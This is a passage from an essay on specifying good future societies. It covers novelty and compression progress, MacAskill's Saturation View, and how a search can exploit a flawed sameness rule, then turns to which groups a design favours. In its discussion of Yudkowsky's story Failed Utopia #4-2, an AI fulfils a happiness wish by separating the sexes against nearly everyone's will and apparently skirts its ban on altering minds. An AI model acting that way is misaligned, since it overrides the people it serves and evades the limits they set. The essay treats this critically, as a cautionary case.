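*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom helps organisms decide when to stop using a known source of reward and look for a better one. If boredom had no other value, a civilisation that had finished looking could forever repeat the best experience it had found. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but says they now want novelty for its own sake, much as they still enjoy sex when they use birth control.

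Some readers doubted that most people want this much novelty. One pointed to people who are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and who want a new car mainly for status. Another contrasted players who enjoy thousands of rounds of Mario Kart with players who must have the latest Final Fantasy. A third replied that even these lives change from year to year, and that people would find a world as static as a video game unbearable. Psychologists who study "psychological richness" treat how varied and interesting a person's experiences are as separate from happiness. Researchers could therefore ask people how much enjoyment they would give up for more variety, although the answers would not show whether Peer is making a mistake.

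### Interest as progress in compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes a measure of interest based on learning. An observer who finds a pattern in their observations can store those observations in fewer bits. For example, Newton's law of gravity is short, but it saves a lot of space in a record of falling apples. On this theory, something is beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting only while the observer's description is getting shorter. If *L*(*t*) is the number of bits the observer needs at time *t*, interest is −d*L*/d*t*, the rate at which *L* falls.

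The numbers below are invented to show how the measure works.

| Experience | Bits needed before | Bits needed after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour in a dark room | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| An hour of white noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| First hour with a new tune | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Second hour with the tune | 600 | 590 | 10 |

An observer has no new pattern to learn from a dark room, whose pattern it already knows, or from white noise, which has none. A measure based on surprise would still rate the noise highly, because nobody can predict it. A learner that sought surprise could get stuck watching static on an untuned television.

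A listener's total progress on one tune can't exceed the difference in length between their first description of it and the shortest possible one, however long they take. If the first description takes 1,000 bits and the shortest takes 580, the tune offers this listener 420 bits of interest in total. A faster learner gets the same amount sooner. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he says that learning is fun but uses up fun.

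Compression progress can't replace a measure of enjoyment. Schmidhuber deliberately leaves out pleasures such as a hot bath on a cold day, so a designer who maximised compression progress alone would have no reason to provide them.

The measure also covers only past progress, while a designer wants to know what people will find interesting before they spend years on it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They prove that an idealised learner's chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time it has worked since the last one. Their experiments with three simple kinds of computing system support the result. Human pursuits may behave differently, but the theorem gives a very long-lived person some reason to leave a subject in which they stopped learning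 long ago.

### Whether novelty runs out

Moving on helps only if there is something new to do. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Rubik's Cube. A person who solves their first Cube may discover general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. They learn less from a second Cube or a larger one. Cleverer people learn faster, so it might seem that they run out of fun sooner.

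Yudkowsky replies that smarter minds also have more to learn. A chimpanzee can't learn any of those ideas from a Cube. The problems worth doing are neither trivial nor impossible, and learning makes some of them trivial but brings others within reach. The number of problems a brain can represent grows exponentially with its size, *N*. Yudkowsky argues that even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as fast as *N*², there would be far more than anyone could get through before outgrowing that level of intelligence. His conclusion depends on how many enjoyable problems there are to begin with and how long each one takes, but he doesn't estimate either.

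Yudkowsky finds some further support in the computer science problem of how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. The longest-running machine with four internal states stops after 107 steps, and the record for five states is 47,176,870. No single program can work out the answer for every size, which suggests that endlessly many insights don't follow from earlier ones. He admits that few people would want to spend eternity studying such machines. One reader thought that solving yet another arbitrary mathematical problem was no better than carving another table leg. The reader also expected people to eventually copy insights from brain to brain, so that an insight would have to be new to everybody to be fun.

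Bostrom is more pessimistic about large discoveries. *Deep Utopia* predicts that the world will probably be most interesting around the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps for a decade or so. Interestingness would then gradually fall below the level of even quite stagnant periods in history, because the most important discoveries would already have been made. Interestingness may also decline over a person's life. According to the *Book Review*, Bostrom jokes that his lectures can't be as interesting to his students as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one.

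But Bostrom doesn't think stagnation has to be tedious. A kaleidoscope follows fixed rules and still produces new patterns, and many pleasures don't depend on novelty. He suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. A discount for repetition that suits discoveries could therefore be wrong for tea. The discount might also need to fade with time, since a reader of *In Praise of Boredom* pointed out that people regain their interest in strawberries after six months without them.

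Bostrom suggests changing the standard of what counts as interesting for someone who has run out of art, so that they notice ever finer differences. This makes the sameness rule finer, as the aliens did with their pixels. It would extend a worthwhile life if the finer differences are worth noticing, and otherwise would only disguise a repetitive one.

### Why common principles favour identical lives

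A civilisation that can copy minds must decide whether repetition matters between lives too. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and no two lives are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone lives a copy of the best life in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely held principles together imply the opposite. One is the Pareto principle from Harsanyi's argument, which favours any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. Under the other, Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

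Suppose Variety consists of three very different people at 8, 9 and 10. If we raise the first two to 10 and keep their lives different, the new world is better than Variety by Pareto. The new world and Homogeneity both have three people at 10, so they are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety.

Almost all prominent views in population ethics accept both principles. On most of them, a civilisation with fixed resources should find the life that yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy it as many times as it can. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

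MacAskill thinks two good reasons for variety don't fully explain its appeal: it helps a society explore and learn, and it is a sensible hedge when nobody knows what is valuable. He imagines a moment more wonderful than anything in history, which a civilisation never creates because it can use the same resources to repeat a very slightly better one. It seems a terrible loss that nobody ever has that experience. The first *David* and the first journey to the South Pole also seem to matter more than the thousandth of each.

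His other main argument starts from preferences about a single life. Offered an enormously long life, most people would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. If utilitarians are right that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, the same preference should apply across lives. This argument gives someone who thinks Peer's life is fine no reason to change their mind, and MacAskill accepts in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that people who don't prefer variety are unlikely to find the view convincing.

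### How the Saturation View discounts copies

MacAskill pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds brightness, which he calls illumination, at its own point and nearby. The brightness at a point rises more slowly as experiences add to it and has an upper limit, so a new experience adds most where the wheel is still dark. The value of a world is the total brightness of its good experiences minus a similar total for its bad ones.

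In symbols, let *I*⁺(*s*) be the intensity at point *s*, meaning all the positive wellbeing at or near that point, and let *I*⁻(*s*) be the same for negative wellbeing. The function *φ* turns intensity into brightness between 0 and 1, and *C*(*s*) says how much value is available at *s*. The value of a world is then

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*),

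where *μ* measures the size of each region.

The draft illustrates this with a toy model, a three-by-three grid of types in which *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). An experience of any of the eight outer types spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner type affects four cells and an edge type affects six. Experiences that are barely good or barely bad belong to the central cell and affect only that cell.

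Suppose a world contains two red experiences at 3 and 5, a purple one at 6 and a turquoise one at −4. Put red and turquoise in different corners, with purple on the edge next to red. The value then works out as follows:

- The red experiences total 8 and add 2 to each of four cells.
- The purple experience adds 1 to each of six cells, including those four, so four cells have a positive intensity of 3 and two have 1.
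- Since *φ*(3) = 0.75 and *φ*(1) = 0.5, the positive brightness is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.
- The turquoise experience puts a negative intensity of 1 in each of four cells, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2.

The world is worth 2. A world with only one type of experience is always worth less than 6, however many copies it contains, because no type reaches more than six cells. The value of a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9.

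In the full view, the second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, and the discount becomes large only when there are very many copies. MacAskill rejects the alternative of counting identical experiences once and slightly different ones in full, because the best future could then be an enormous number of nearly identical lives that differ only in details such as the shade of an object in the background.

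This view makes eutopia hard to reach. A future full of varied and joyful lives could still achieve only a small part of the possible value if all of them were based on human life, because it would leave out alien and artificial forms of life. Variety could also suffer if everyone, choosing well for themselves, picked the same best life, so people who value variety might agree to live differently from one another.

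### Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion and extreme gambles

On the toy grid, the value comes close to 9 when enough people with high wellbeing are spread over all eight outer types. A world of 10¹⁰⁰ people with wellbeing 0.001 can add value only in the central cell and is worth less than 1. No number of barely worthwhile lives can make up the difference, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false in this model.

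MacAskill accepts both steps of Parfit's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, adding good lives and then equalizing everyone's wellbeing, if the types of experience stay the same. But a world where every life is barely worth living lacks the types of experience that exist only at high levels of wellbeing, and losing that variety can outweigh the gain.

This answer assumes that barely good experiences can brighten only a limited part of the wheel, which MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. One of his defences is that a plausible theory should avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. That may be a reason to accept the assumption, but then the view doesn't independently explain why the conclusion is wrong. His other defence is that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely pleasant version, while few kinds of experience are always barely pleasant.

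The second defence works better for experiences than for whole lives. In what Parfit called a rollercoaster life, great joy and great suffering almost cancel out, so a barely worthwhile life can contain every kind of experience. MacAskill prefers to count experiences, partly because counting lives could favour helping a person with an unusual life over a worse-off person with a common one. He therefore accepts a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which the huge population has rollercoaster lives, and says he doesn't find it repugnant.

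Because value has a ceiling, a tiny chance of an enormous population can't outweigh a good future that is certain. If the certain future has half the greatest possible value, a gamble that yields nothing when it fails needs at least a 50% chance of success to match it. On the total view, however, a large enough payoff would make the gamble better at any odds above zero.

### Variety that benefits nobody

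Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In the three-person example, one person drops from 10 to 9, another drops from 10 to 8, and the third stays at 10. MacAskill answers that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who thinks art or nature matters for its own sake must also reject Pareto. He compares the people in Variety to moments in one life, arguing that there is no reason to object to a moment that could have been better if it makes the whole life richer.

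The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one person lives through all of a varied life and may want it to be varied, while nobody lives through all the lives in Variety. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life, but a critic who thinks the differences between people matter has little reason to agree. A critic who adds up wellbeing can't object merely that nobody experiences the pattern, since nobody experiences the sum either, but can still say that every unit in the sum is good for somebody.

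A reader suggested that the monoculture problem might come from a mistaken account of wellbeing. If a good life requires relationships with people unlike oneself, copies of one person wouldn't have the best lives. A designer would have to copy whole communities instead. The reader didn't think a universe full of improved copies of Earth was obviously worse than a more varied one. Anyone who agrees may care more about the variety people can encounter than about variety across the universe.

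Another reader, Vitalik, worried that the view might favour inequality. If a billion people have similar, moderately good lives, it might favour giving extra resources to one of them, who could become the first wealthy tycoon. MacAskill admits that this can happen, but only if the extra resources change what the person's life is like, because wellbeing alone doesn't affect an experience's type. If two worlds are equally varied, the view never prefers one because it is less equal.

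### Lives elsewhere and very bad worlds

On the Saturation View, the value of creating a life depends on which lives exist elsewhere. Critics of such views ask why the happiness of ancient Egyptians should affect whom we create now. MacAskill answers that it affects the choice only if the new lives would closely resemble theirs. If copies of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to create something else.

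He also expects the discount to be negligible in ordinary cases. He suggests a curve, *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*¹⁰)^(1/10), that stays almost straight until brightness gets close to its limit. At an intensity of 0.5, it gives a value within about one part in 10,000 of 0.5, while the toy curve gives 0.33. Where the curve is almost straight, the view agrees with the total view, which protects ordinary choices. But the examples that count against the total view involve enormous numbers, and in those cases distant lives can matter a great deal.

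A reader pointed out that in an infinite and varied universe, each possible kind of experience might already exist infinitely many times. Every kind would then already contribute its maximum value, so nothing anyone did could add more. The Forethought draft recognises this problem. MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Another happy life would then still improve the world, but by an infinitely small amount.

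Suffering is the hardest case for discounting repeated experiences. If total happiness has a limit but total suffering does not, enough slightly bad lives could outweigh any paradise, and a tiny chance of vast suffering could dominate every decision. If total suffering has a limit too, adding similar suffering to a world that already contains enough of it makes almost no difference to that world's value. Creating a trillion more victims together with one barely happy person could then be better than doing nothing.

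MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against the view. He replies that any theory with a limit on badness has similar results when combined with maximising expected value. He would set the limit so high that the problem arises only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. But each victim's pain would be as bad for them as if they were the only one. Someone who believes that this determines how bad the pain is for the world must reject the limit and accept that tiny risks dominate, or stop maximising expected value.

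It is also unclear whether variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill weakly feels that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one that repeats the worst of them, but some of his readers disagree. Treating all bad experiences as one type would make the view consistent with their judgment.

### Who decides what counts as the same

Every result so far depends on how the designer divides experiences into kinds. MacAskill says that, for now, readers can treat the types and the distances between them as mathematical structures chosen to give a plausible ranking. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that such a map of experiences will just reproduce its makers' intuitions. The institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, thinks variety matters because free people discover what is worth doing by living differently, as John Stuart Mill argued. Any ranking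 of futures relies on intuitions somewhere, so that part of the objection doesn't apply only to the Saturation View. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can yet map experiences that no one has had.

*A Formula for Fun* arrives at the sameness rule differently. It considers maximising the total amount of fun, the number of different kinds of fun, or the rate at which fun grows, and then combines the three. The resulting formula counts every joy but gives less credit for repeats. It also has terms for protecting the worst-off, reaching great heights and using energy sparingly, among others. The paper then describes an adversary who can change only the sameness rule, and finds that this is enough to ruin the future.

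A small example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose an intensity of *I* in one type is worth 100*I*/(100 + *I*), so no type is worth more than 100. World M has 1,000 units of enjoyment in a single type, and world V has 100 units in each of nine types.

| Rule | Value of M | Value of V | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up enjoyment with no discount | 1,000 | 900 | M |
| Discount, with nine different types in V | 90.9 | 450 | V |
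| Discount, treating V's nine types as one | 90.9 | 90 | M |
| Discount, treating every one-unit experience as its own type | 990 | 891 | M |

If the rule is too coarse, V's variety disappears, and if it is too fine, almost nothing counts as a repeat and the discount barely applies. V wins under a wide range of rules between these extremes. It still wins, with a score of 163, if the rule groups its nine types into just two, one containing four of them and the other five. If the rule instead splits each original type evenly into smaller ones, V stays ahead until there are 80 smaller types for each original.

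That range is less reassuring when a designer searches for the future with the highest score, because the search will find whatever the rule gets wrong. *A Formula for Fun* describes four ways this could happen:

- Under a very coarse rule, the best future is a small museum, with a few masterpieces created once each and the rest of the universe left empty.
- Under a very fine rule, it is an enormous number of barely happy near-copies.
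- Under an inconsistent rule, a few experiences repeated in a cycle can count as new every time.
- If the rule exaggerates differences that are cheap to produce, the universe fills with trivial variations.

The author's first fix is to compare each experience with everything that has already happened, instead of with past experiences one at a time. A repeating cycle of experiences then gets credit only the first time through. The Saturation View does something similar by adding up all the wellbeing near each point in the space of possible experiences. It also gives each region of that space a size, so dividing one region into ten doesn't increase the total value available. But someone still has to decide how big each region is and which experiences are close to each other.

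The second repair credits a person's development rather than the mere occurrence of an experience. The ten-thousandth child who learns to read counts in full because that child has changed, while a mind created only to repeat an old joy gets almost no credit. The author admits that an adversary could respond by manufacturing short-lived minds with fake development. This repair also gives no credit for Bostrom's cup of tea unless ordinary enjoyment counts separately.

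Human judgement could supply a rule for discounting familiar experiences. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a framework called OMNI, which uses language models trained on human writing to identify what is new and worthwhile. They say it works in practice, but doubt that it would suit subjects people haven't explored or minds that learn differently from humans.

The last repair is to treat the sameness rule as a value judgement, as uncertain as any other. *Specifying a Good Post-Scarcity Future* proposes judging a future by several reasonable rules and giving extra weight to the ones on which it does worst. In the example, choosing V loses 1% of the value if its nine types are really one, and 10% if every experience is its own type. If V really has nine types, it is worth almost five times as much as M.

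## Checking which groups a design favours

A future can score well on total enjoyment and variety even if its designer planned it around only some of its inhabitants. Edgeworth did this openly when he argued for the privileges of his own class and sex. Other designers want to benefit everyone but leave some people out because they never think to ask about them.

### A wish with 107 precautions

In Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell with an extraordinarily beautiful woman he has never met. An AI appears to him as a withered figure and explains that a "wise fool" raised it from infancy and gave it one wish, for people to be happy. The fool added 107 precautions, including that the AI must not want to lie or tamper with human minds. The AI then became enormously powerful in about three hours.

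The AI has made Stephen young again and stopped him from ageing. It has set up guards against lethal violence, and his body will heal any lesser injury. But it has decided that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it won't do. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, apparently Venus, and created new partners for both. The woman in the cell is a conscious person, five minutes old, made for men like Stephen. He won't see his wife Helen or his daughter Lisa for decades.

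Stephen objects, as the AI expected. The AI knows how people would have wanted the fool to program it, but the fool didn't program it to care about that. One precaution does help, because it makes the AI shut down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. Already 89.8% have, and the AI vanishes moments later, but its changes remain.

The AI expects people to be considerably happier after about a week. If it is right and everyone's enjoyment rises from 6 to 9, then the sum, the average, the product and the level of the worst-off person all rise, and men and women gain equally. Judging by any of these measures would therefore favour a world that almost everyone in it rejected. One reader argued that the AI had also evaded the ban on tampering with minds by building surroundings that would change what people wanted.

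Yudkowsky explained the idea behind the story in the preceding post, *Interpersonal Entanglement*. That post discusses a chat-room remark that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky uses "catgirl" to mean a romantic partner without consciousness. He thinks people should prefer the lair to any proposed utopia that is less fun, which rules out a surprising number of proposals.

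His objection to the lair is that love between two conscious people may be the most complicated thing humans enjoy. Each has to understand the other's mind and shares some of the other's feelings. A partner with no feelings would turn this into a single-player game and make human life simpler, much as abolishing boredom would.

Yudkowsky accepts that men and women have a problem. They evolved to need each other but not to make each other happy, because their reproductive interests conflict. A woman must invest nine months in a child, while a man may invest only a few minutes. They also differ, on average, in how often they want sex. If everyone had a made-to-order partner, men and women might end up on opposite sides of the galaxy, which Yudkowsky calls running away from the problem. He bets that a few psychological nudges to both sexes could remove most of the needless frustration, but admits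 he can't show that his wish for humanity to stay together should bind people who don't share it.

One reader replied that if designed partners could make people far happier than human partners do, keeping human partners might be an enormous sacrifice. Another asked whether a partner without consciousness is worse than involuntary celibacy. The partners in the story are conscious and have feelings, so love can still be mutual. The remaining objections are that nobody agreed to the change and that the AI created people to please other people.

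### How readers divided over the story

Many readers thought this world was good enough, or even wonderful. Nobody in it ages or dies by violence, and several readers noted that single people would do especially well. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it, and whether as many women would defend the same story told from Helen's side. But he said he would probably swap the present world for this one if he could, because people are dying now and the swap would allow more time to build something better. One reader suggested the name "mehtopia" for a world that is much better than ours but much worse than it could be.

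Other readers pointed out that people would lose parents, siblings and friends as well as lovers. One reader criticised the story itself for assuming that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that people need the other sex only for romance. This reader thought that women appear in it only as partners, and that even a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had deliberately depicted a failure and that the AI doesn't speak for him. The story covers perhaps ten minutes of a man's shock and grief, and mentioning his colleagues or teammates would have weakened it.

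That reply explains why the AI forgets about friendship, but the critic's point also applies to the story's choice to present the broken marriage as the loss. The AI mentions Lisa, but Stephen never asks about her. A reader who saw only the broken marriage might add a 108th precaution, against separating couples. The AI could then keep every couple together and still send unmarried daughters to a different planet from their fathers. The story leaves out gay people entirely, and one reader could only guess that they were on a moon somewhere.

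### A world for one kind of man

*The outline of Maletopia*, a LessWrong post by DeVliegendeHollander, describes a world that, unlike the AI's, is meant to be attractive, at least to men who like traditional masculinity. Robots do most of the work and people live on a basic income. The author thinks many men have instincts for fighting and group loyalty that suited small raids with bows and arrows but are dangerous in an age of nuclear weapons. The author also thinks suppressing these instincts makes men miserable, so Maletopia gives them a safe outlet.

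The outlet is a team version of mixed martial arts, with teams called tribes and matches called raids. Before a raid, both sides pile up money and valuables, which the winners parade around and share out. Fighters get no other pay. Fans have to train too, and the tribe's gym becomes a second home where members drink and talk. They also help each other move house.

Not all men want this, and those who fight used to argue with those who don't about what a real man is. Maletopia ends the argument by dividing men into two genders. The Mannfolk fight, value toughness and tend to treat women as sexual objects, while the Mentsh dislike fighting, value empathy and treat women as equals. Women say openly which they prefer, and those who prefer Mannfolk "will put up with some sexism".

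Discrimination is illegal in society at large but legal inside private groups, so many tribes admit only straight men of one ethnicity, and some are openly racist. The author defends this by arguing that nothing important depends on membership, since nobody needs a job and anyone left out can found another group. The author adds that Maletopia is only one part of a larger utopia, where about 90% of people pursue quite different interests. In the author's view, oppression comes from competition for resources, so it would make no sense when everyone has enough.

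Critics answered that being a woman or a Mentsh there would be miserable. One woman thought the raids sounded fun but expected most teams to exclude her. She would also want a tough, masculine partner who respected her as an equal, and the author didn't seem to think such a partner was possible. The post does include tribes of women fighters, so she could probably find a team, but finding a partner would be harder.

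### Whether people can build their own world instead

The defence depends on membership being unimportant, but the post also describes the tribe as a brotherhood and a second home. If belonging matters that much to members, being shut out can hurt. People who are turned away could start another group with its own gym, but they would still be without the friends who rejected them. Keynes's relative needs are also a problem because, as one reader objected, status will always be scarce. The author doubted that status alone could explain serious oppression. That may be true of violence, but people can lose a good deal of enjoyment without it.

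Dating exposes people outside the tribe to its views. The author expects women who want equality to choose Mentsh, which works if women who like toughness don't mind sexism. But suppose a woman would get 3 units of enjoyment a day from a partner's toughness and 3 from being treated as an equal. An egalitarian fighter would give her 6, while a typical man of either gender would give her only 3. Another reader told the woman who liked the raids that such men exist, and that in many ways he was one. The two genders would make men like him harder to find, although the author imagines orders of knights who try to combine the two ideals.

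The design also needs a shared culture, because two male genders can settle the argument about who is a real man only if nearly everyone uses them. The author expects mainstream culture to disappear, and a reader doubted that such clear categories could form without it. If everyone does use them, a man who thinks the division is nonsense can found a group that rejects the labels, but he can't stop people outside it from asking which kind he is and labelling him.

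People with unusual combinations of interests may find no group to join. If one person in 10,000 would enjoy the same mix of activities, a region of 100,000 people has only about 10 of them, which is too few for a team that needs 20 people living near each other. The team would still be 10 people short even if material abundance provided it with a building.

The defence is weakest for children. Schooling is compulsory only until puberty, and the post doesn't explain who raises children or whether a tribe's rules apply at home. A boy who hates fighting might grow up among men who despise cowardice. A reader pointed out that teaching a daughter that women are bad at mathematics cuts off many of her possible futures. The author agreed that this was bad, but denied that it was dehumanising or led to worse aggression. But the daughter might still never learn enough mathematics to discover that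 she liked it. A general scheme for letting people choose their communities would face the same problem, since children don't choose where they start.

### People who have learned to want less

The daughter might grow up content. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by ceasing to want what they can't have. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so a rule that counts only satisfied wants gives no reason to put them within its reach.

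Elster distinguishes preferences that just follow circumstances from preferences that change through learning. Suppose a farm worker prefers the countryside, moves to a city and comes to prefer the city. If the worker moves back and soon prefers the countryside again, the preference is probably just following circumstances. If the worker still prefers the city, they more likely learned something by living there.

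Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, asks whether someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill is doing well just because social conditioning has made them satisfied with their lot. Elsewhere, Sen discusses a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. A designer who relied on these answers would have directed medical care to the widowers, although widows were a particularly deprived group.

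In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of southern India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they didn't think of themselves as malnourished and felt no anger about their conditions. Nussbaum proposes a list of things every person should be able to do or be, such as live in good health and take part in politics, so that a government can act without waiting for people to complain.

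A hedonist can reply that these are failures of measurement. The widows may have felt worse than they said, and a hedonimeter would have shown it. This is a fair reply to the survey, but it doesn't help if people really have come to enjoy a narrow life. A designer who wants a high score could then either widen a group's options or teach its members to want less, which may be easier. Anyone who objects to that has to count something besides enjoyment, such as what people are free to do.

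### Disability and the sum of enjoyment

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone who is very easily pleased. Maximising the sum of utility means giving the disabled person less income, so that person loses twice, by getting less utility from each pound and by getting fewer pounds. The mathematics is the same as for Cara and Dan, where the sum was highest when Cara got 80 of the 100 units. Sen takes this as a reason to reject maximising the sum.

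Whether maximising the sum gives disabled people more or less than others depends on how a disability affects enjoyment. Suppose Dan gets as much enjoyment from resources as Cara does, but must first spend 20 units on a wheelchair and care. Cara's enjoyment from *x* units is √*x*, and Dan's from *y* units is √(*y* − 20). The sum is highest when *x* = *y* − 20, so Cara gets 40 of the 100 units and Dan gets 60. A defender of the sum can fairly say that many disabilities are more like this, because the right equipment makes a large difference to someone's life. In a rich enough society, the 20 units hardly matter. But if Dan instead gets half as much enjoyment as Cara from every unit, maximising the sum gives him a fifth of the resources, however rich the society becomes.

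Sen argues that giving priority to the worst-off person may not help someone who is disabled, because a disabled person may not be badly off in utility at all. They may be cheerful by nature, expect little, or believe in a reward after death. If Dan and Cara are both at 7 for enjoyment, they are equally well off under a rule about enjoyment, even if Dan can't leave his house because he has no wheelchair. Sen thinks Dan still has a claim to one, and proposes comparing what people are able to do, such as move about, feed themselves properly and take part in the life of their community.

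Sen's capability approach begins here. The Equity Initiative summarises it as focusing on people's actual freedom to live the kind of life they value, whereas older approaches looked at wealth, utility or access to basic goods and liberties. In a later address in The New York Review of Books, Sen treats individual freedom as a central value in judging a society and contrasts this with the utilitarian "calculus of pleasure and desire". The approach handles the wheelchair case well, but, as with any objective list, somebody still has to choose and weigh the items.

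### Feminist and disability critiques of ideal societies

Feminist writers have objected that plans for a just society often leave out family life. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that theories of justice usually take the family for granted, although women do most of its unpaid work and it is where children first learn what is fair. By this standard, *The outline of Maletopia* is missing a central part. The post describes the gym, the prize money and the parliament, but not who looks after a baby while its father trains. A defender could answer that robots would do the housework. Robots might also do much of the childcare, but parents would still have to agree on how to bring up a child.

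Designs that put women first can leave out other people. In Charlotte Perkins Gilman's novel *Herland* (1915), an all-female country asks women it considers unfit for motherhood to give it up. Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time* (1976) describes a far more equal future, in which men breastfeed and children grow in artificial wombs. Its citizens argue about whether to breed people for desirable traits, but they have already agreed to screen out genes linked to birth defects. In *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013), the disability scholar Alison Kafer criticises this agreement for treating a future without disabled people as indisputable.

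Someone could reply that most people would be glad to lose a painful condition, and that a utopia excludes nobody if its citizens have chosen to be cured. This is persuasive for chronic pain, but less so for Deaf people who value sign language and the communities that use it. Choosing a cure also differs from preventing people of a certain kind from being born, because nobody can ask those people what they want.

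Disabled people's own reports make it harder to justify discounting what people say about their lives as adaptive preferences. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and about 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that dismissing such answers as adaptation to a bad situation is circular. We call a preference adaptive only if we already think the situation is bad, so the label can't be evidence that disability is bad.

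The malnourished women's case is different because there is independent evidence that their situation was bad. Hunger damages health whatever people think of it, and the women's views changed when they learned more. A designer should look for evidence of this kind before overruling what people say about their own lives. Where such evidence is missing, as it often is for disability, people who have lived both with and without a condition are better informed than a designer who has only imagined it.

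### Checks on a design

The simplest check is to score each group separately. The figures below are invented for a world like the one in Yudkowsky's story.

| Group | Share of population | Enjoyment before | Enjoyment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual adults without a happy relationship | 40% | 5 | 9 |
| Heterosexual adults with a happy relationship | 30% | 7 | 8 |
| Gay and bisexual adults | 5% | 6 | 5 |
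| Children | 25% | 7 | 4 |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.15 | 7.25 |

The average rises by 1.1, although 30% of people are in groups that lose. If each group is half male and half female, scoring men and women separately shows the same gain for both and hides the losses. The AI planned its world around sex, so a designer who checks it only by sex will repeat the AI's mistake. It helps to compare people by traits the design doesn't use, such as age, health and whether they have close family of the other sex. Groups may also use survey scales differently or have learned to expect little, so the designer should record what people in each group can do as well as how they say they feel.

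A vote of the whole population doesn't protect small groups either. The AI in the story shuts down only if 90% of people ask for its death, so it could have carried on even if every woman had objected and no man had. Counting each group's votes separately would reveal such opposition. But giving every group a veto would probably block any design, since Alicorn noted about the laws of fun that any ban will disappoint someone. It would be better to treat heavy opposition within one group as a reason to find out what has gone wrong for its members.

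A second check is to swap the groups' roles. In a reversed Maletopia, women would have the tribes and the second homes, and men attracted to them would put up with some sexism. Someone who likes the original but not the reversed version needs a reason for the difference. The post's author would point to testosterone, but a reader cited research finding that boys with a history of physical aggression had lower testosterone at 13 than other boys, so this reason depends on disputed facts. Even if men enjoy fighting more on average, the average wouldn't justify shutting out a woman who enjoys it.

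Okin recommended a similar check. She thought that people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own sex would have to take women's lives seriously. In Yudkowsky's story, men and women get the same treatment, so swapping them doesn't reveal any favouritism, but swapping Stephen with his new partner does. She was created five minutes ago to please men like him, and she tells him she would never have done this to anyone. The check can't determine how much each person should get. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being Cara or Dan, would still choose the 80–20 split.

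The designer should also ask who wrote the list of goods and precautions. The wise fool apparently wrote all 107 precautions alone. A reader of *The outline of Maletopia* asked for a "girltopia", but its author felt under-qualified to write one and guessed that it would let women have children later in life. In a comment on *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky imagined representatives of men and women negotiating over changes to human nature. The women get men who are better at reading their minds. In return, the men ask that the mismatch in desire be reduced more by raising women's desire than by lowering men's. Negotiating is better than relying on one person's list, but Yudkowsky invented both sides' demands, and the bargain is again only about heterosexual couples. Real members of each group would have to add to the list while it could still change. People who don't exist yet, like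 Stephen's partner, can't take part, so somebody else would have to argue for them.

Finally, the designer should look at the people who can't leave. If members of a community have lived elsewhere and come back, their contentment is good evidence that the community suits them. It is weaker evidence if they have nowhere to go, depend on a carer who belongs to the group, or have never seen another way of life. The men on Mars have to rebuild science and industry before they can reach their wives, and the AI expects them to have lost interest by then. Maletopia ends compulsory schooling at about the age when children could start to compare their tribe with other ways of living. A few more years of school and a year living with another group would help them decide whether to stay.

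## Specifying rules and leaving the choice of life to people

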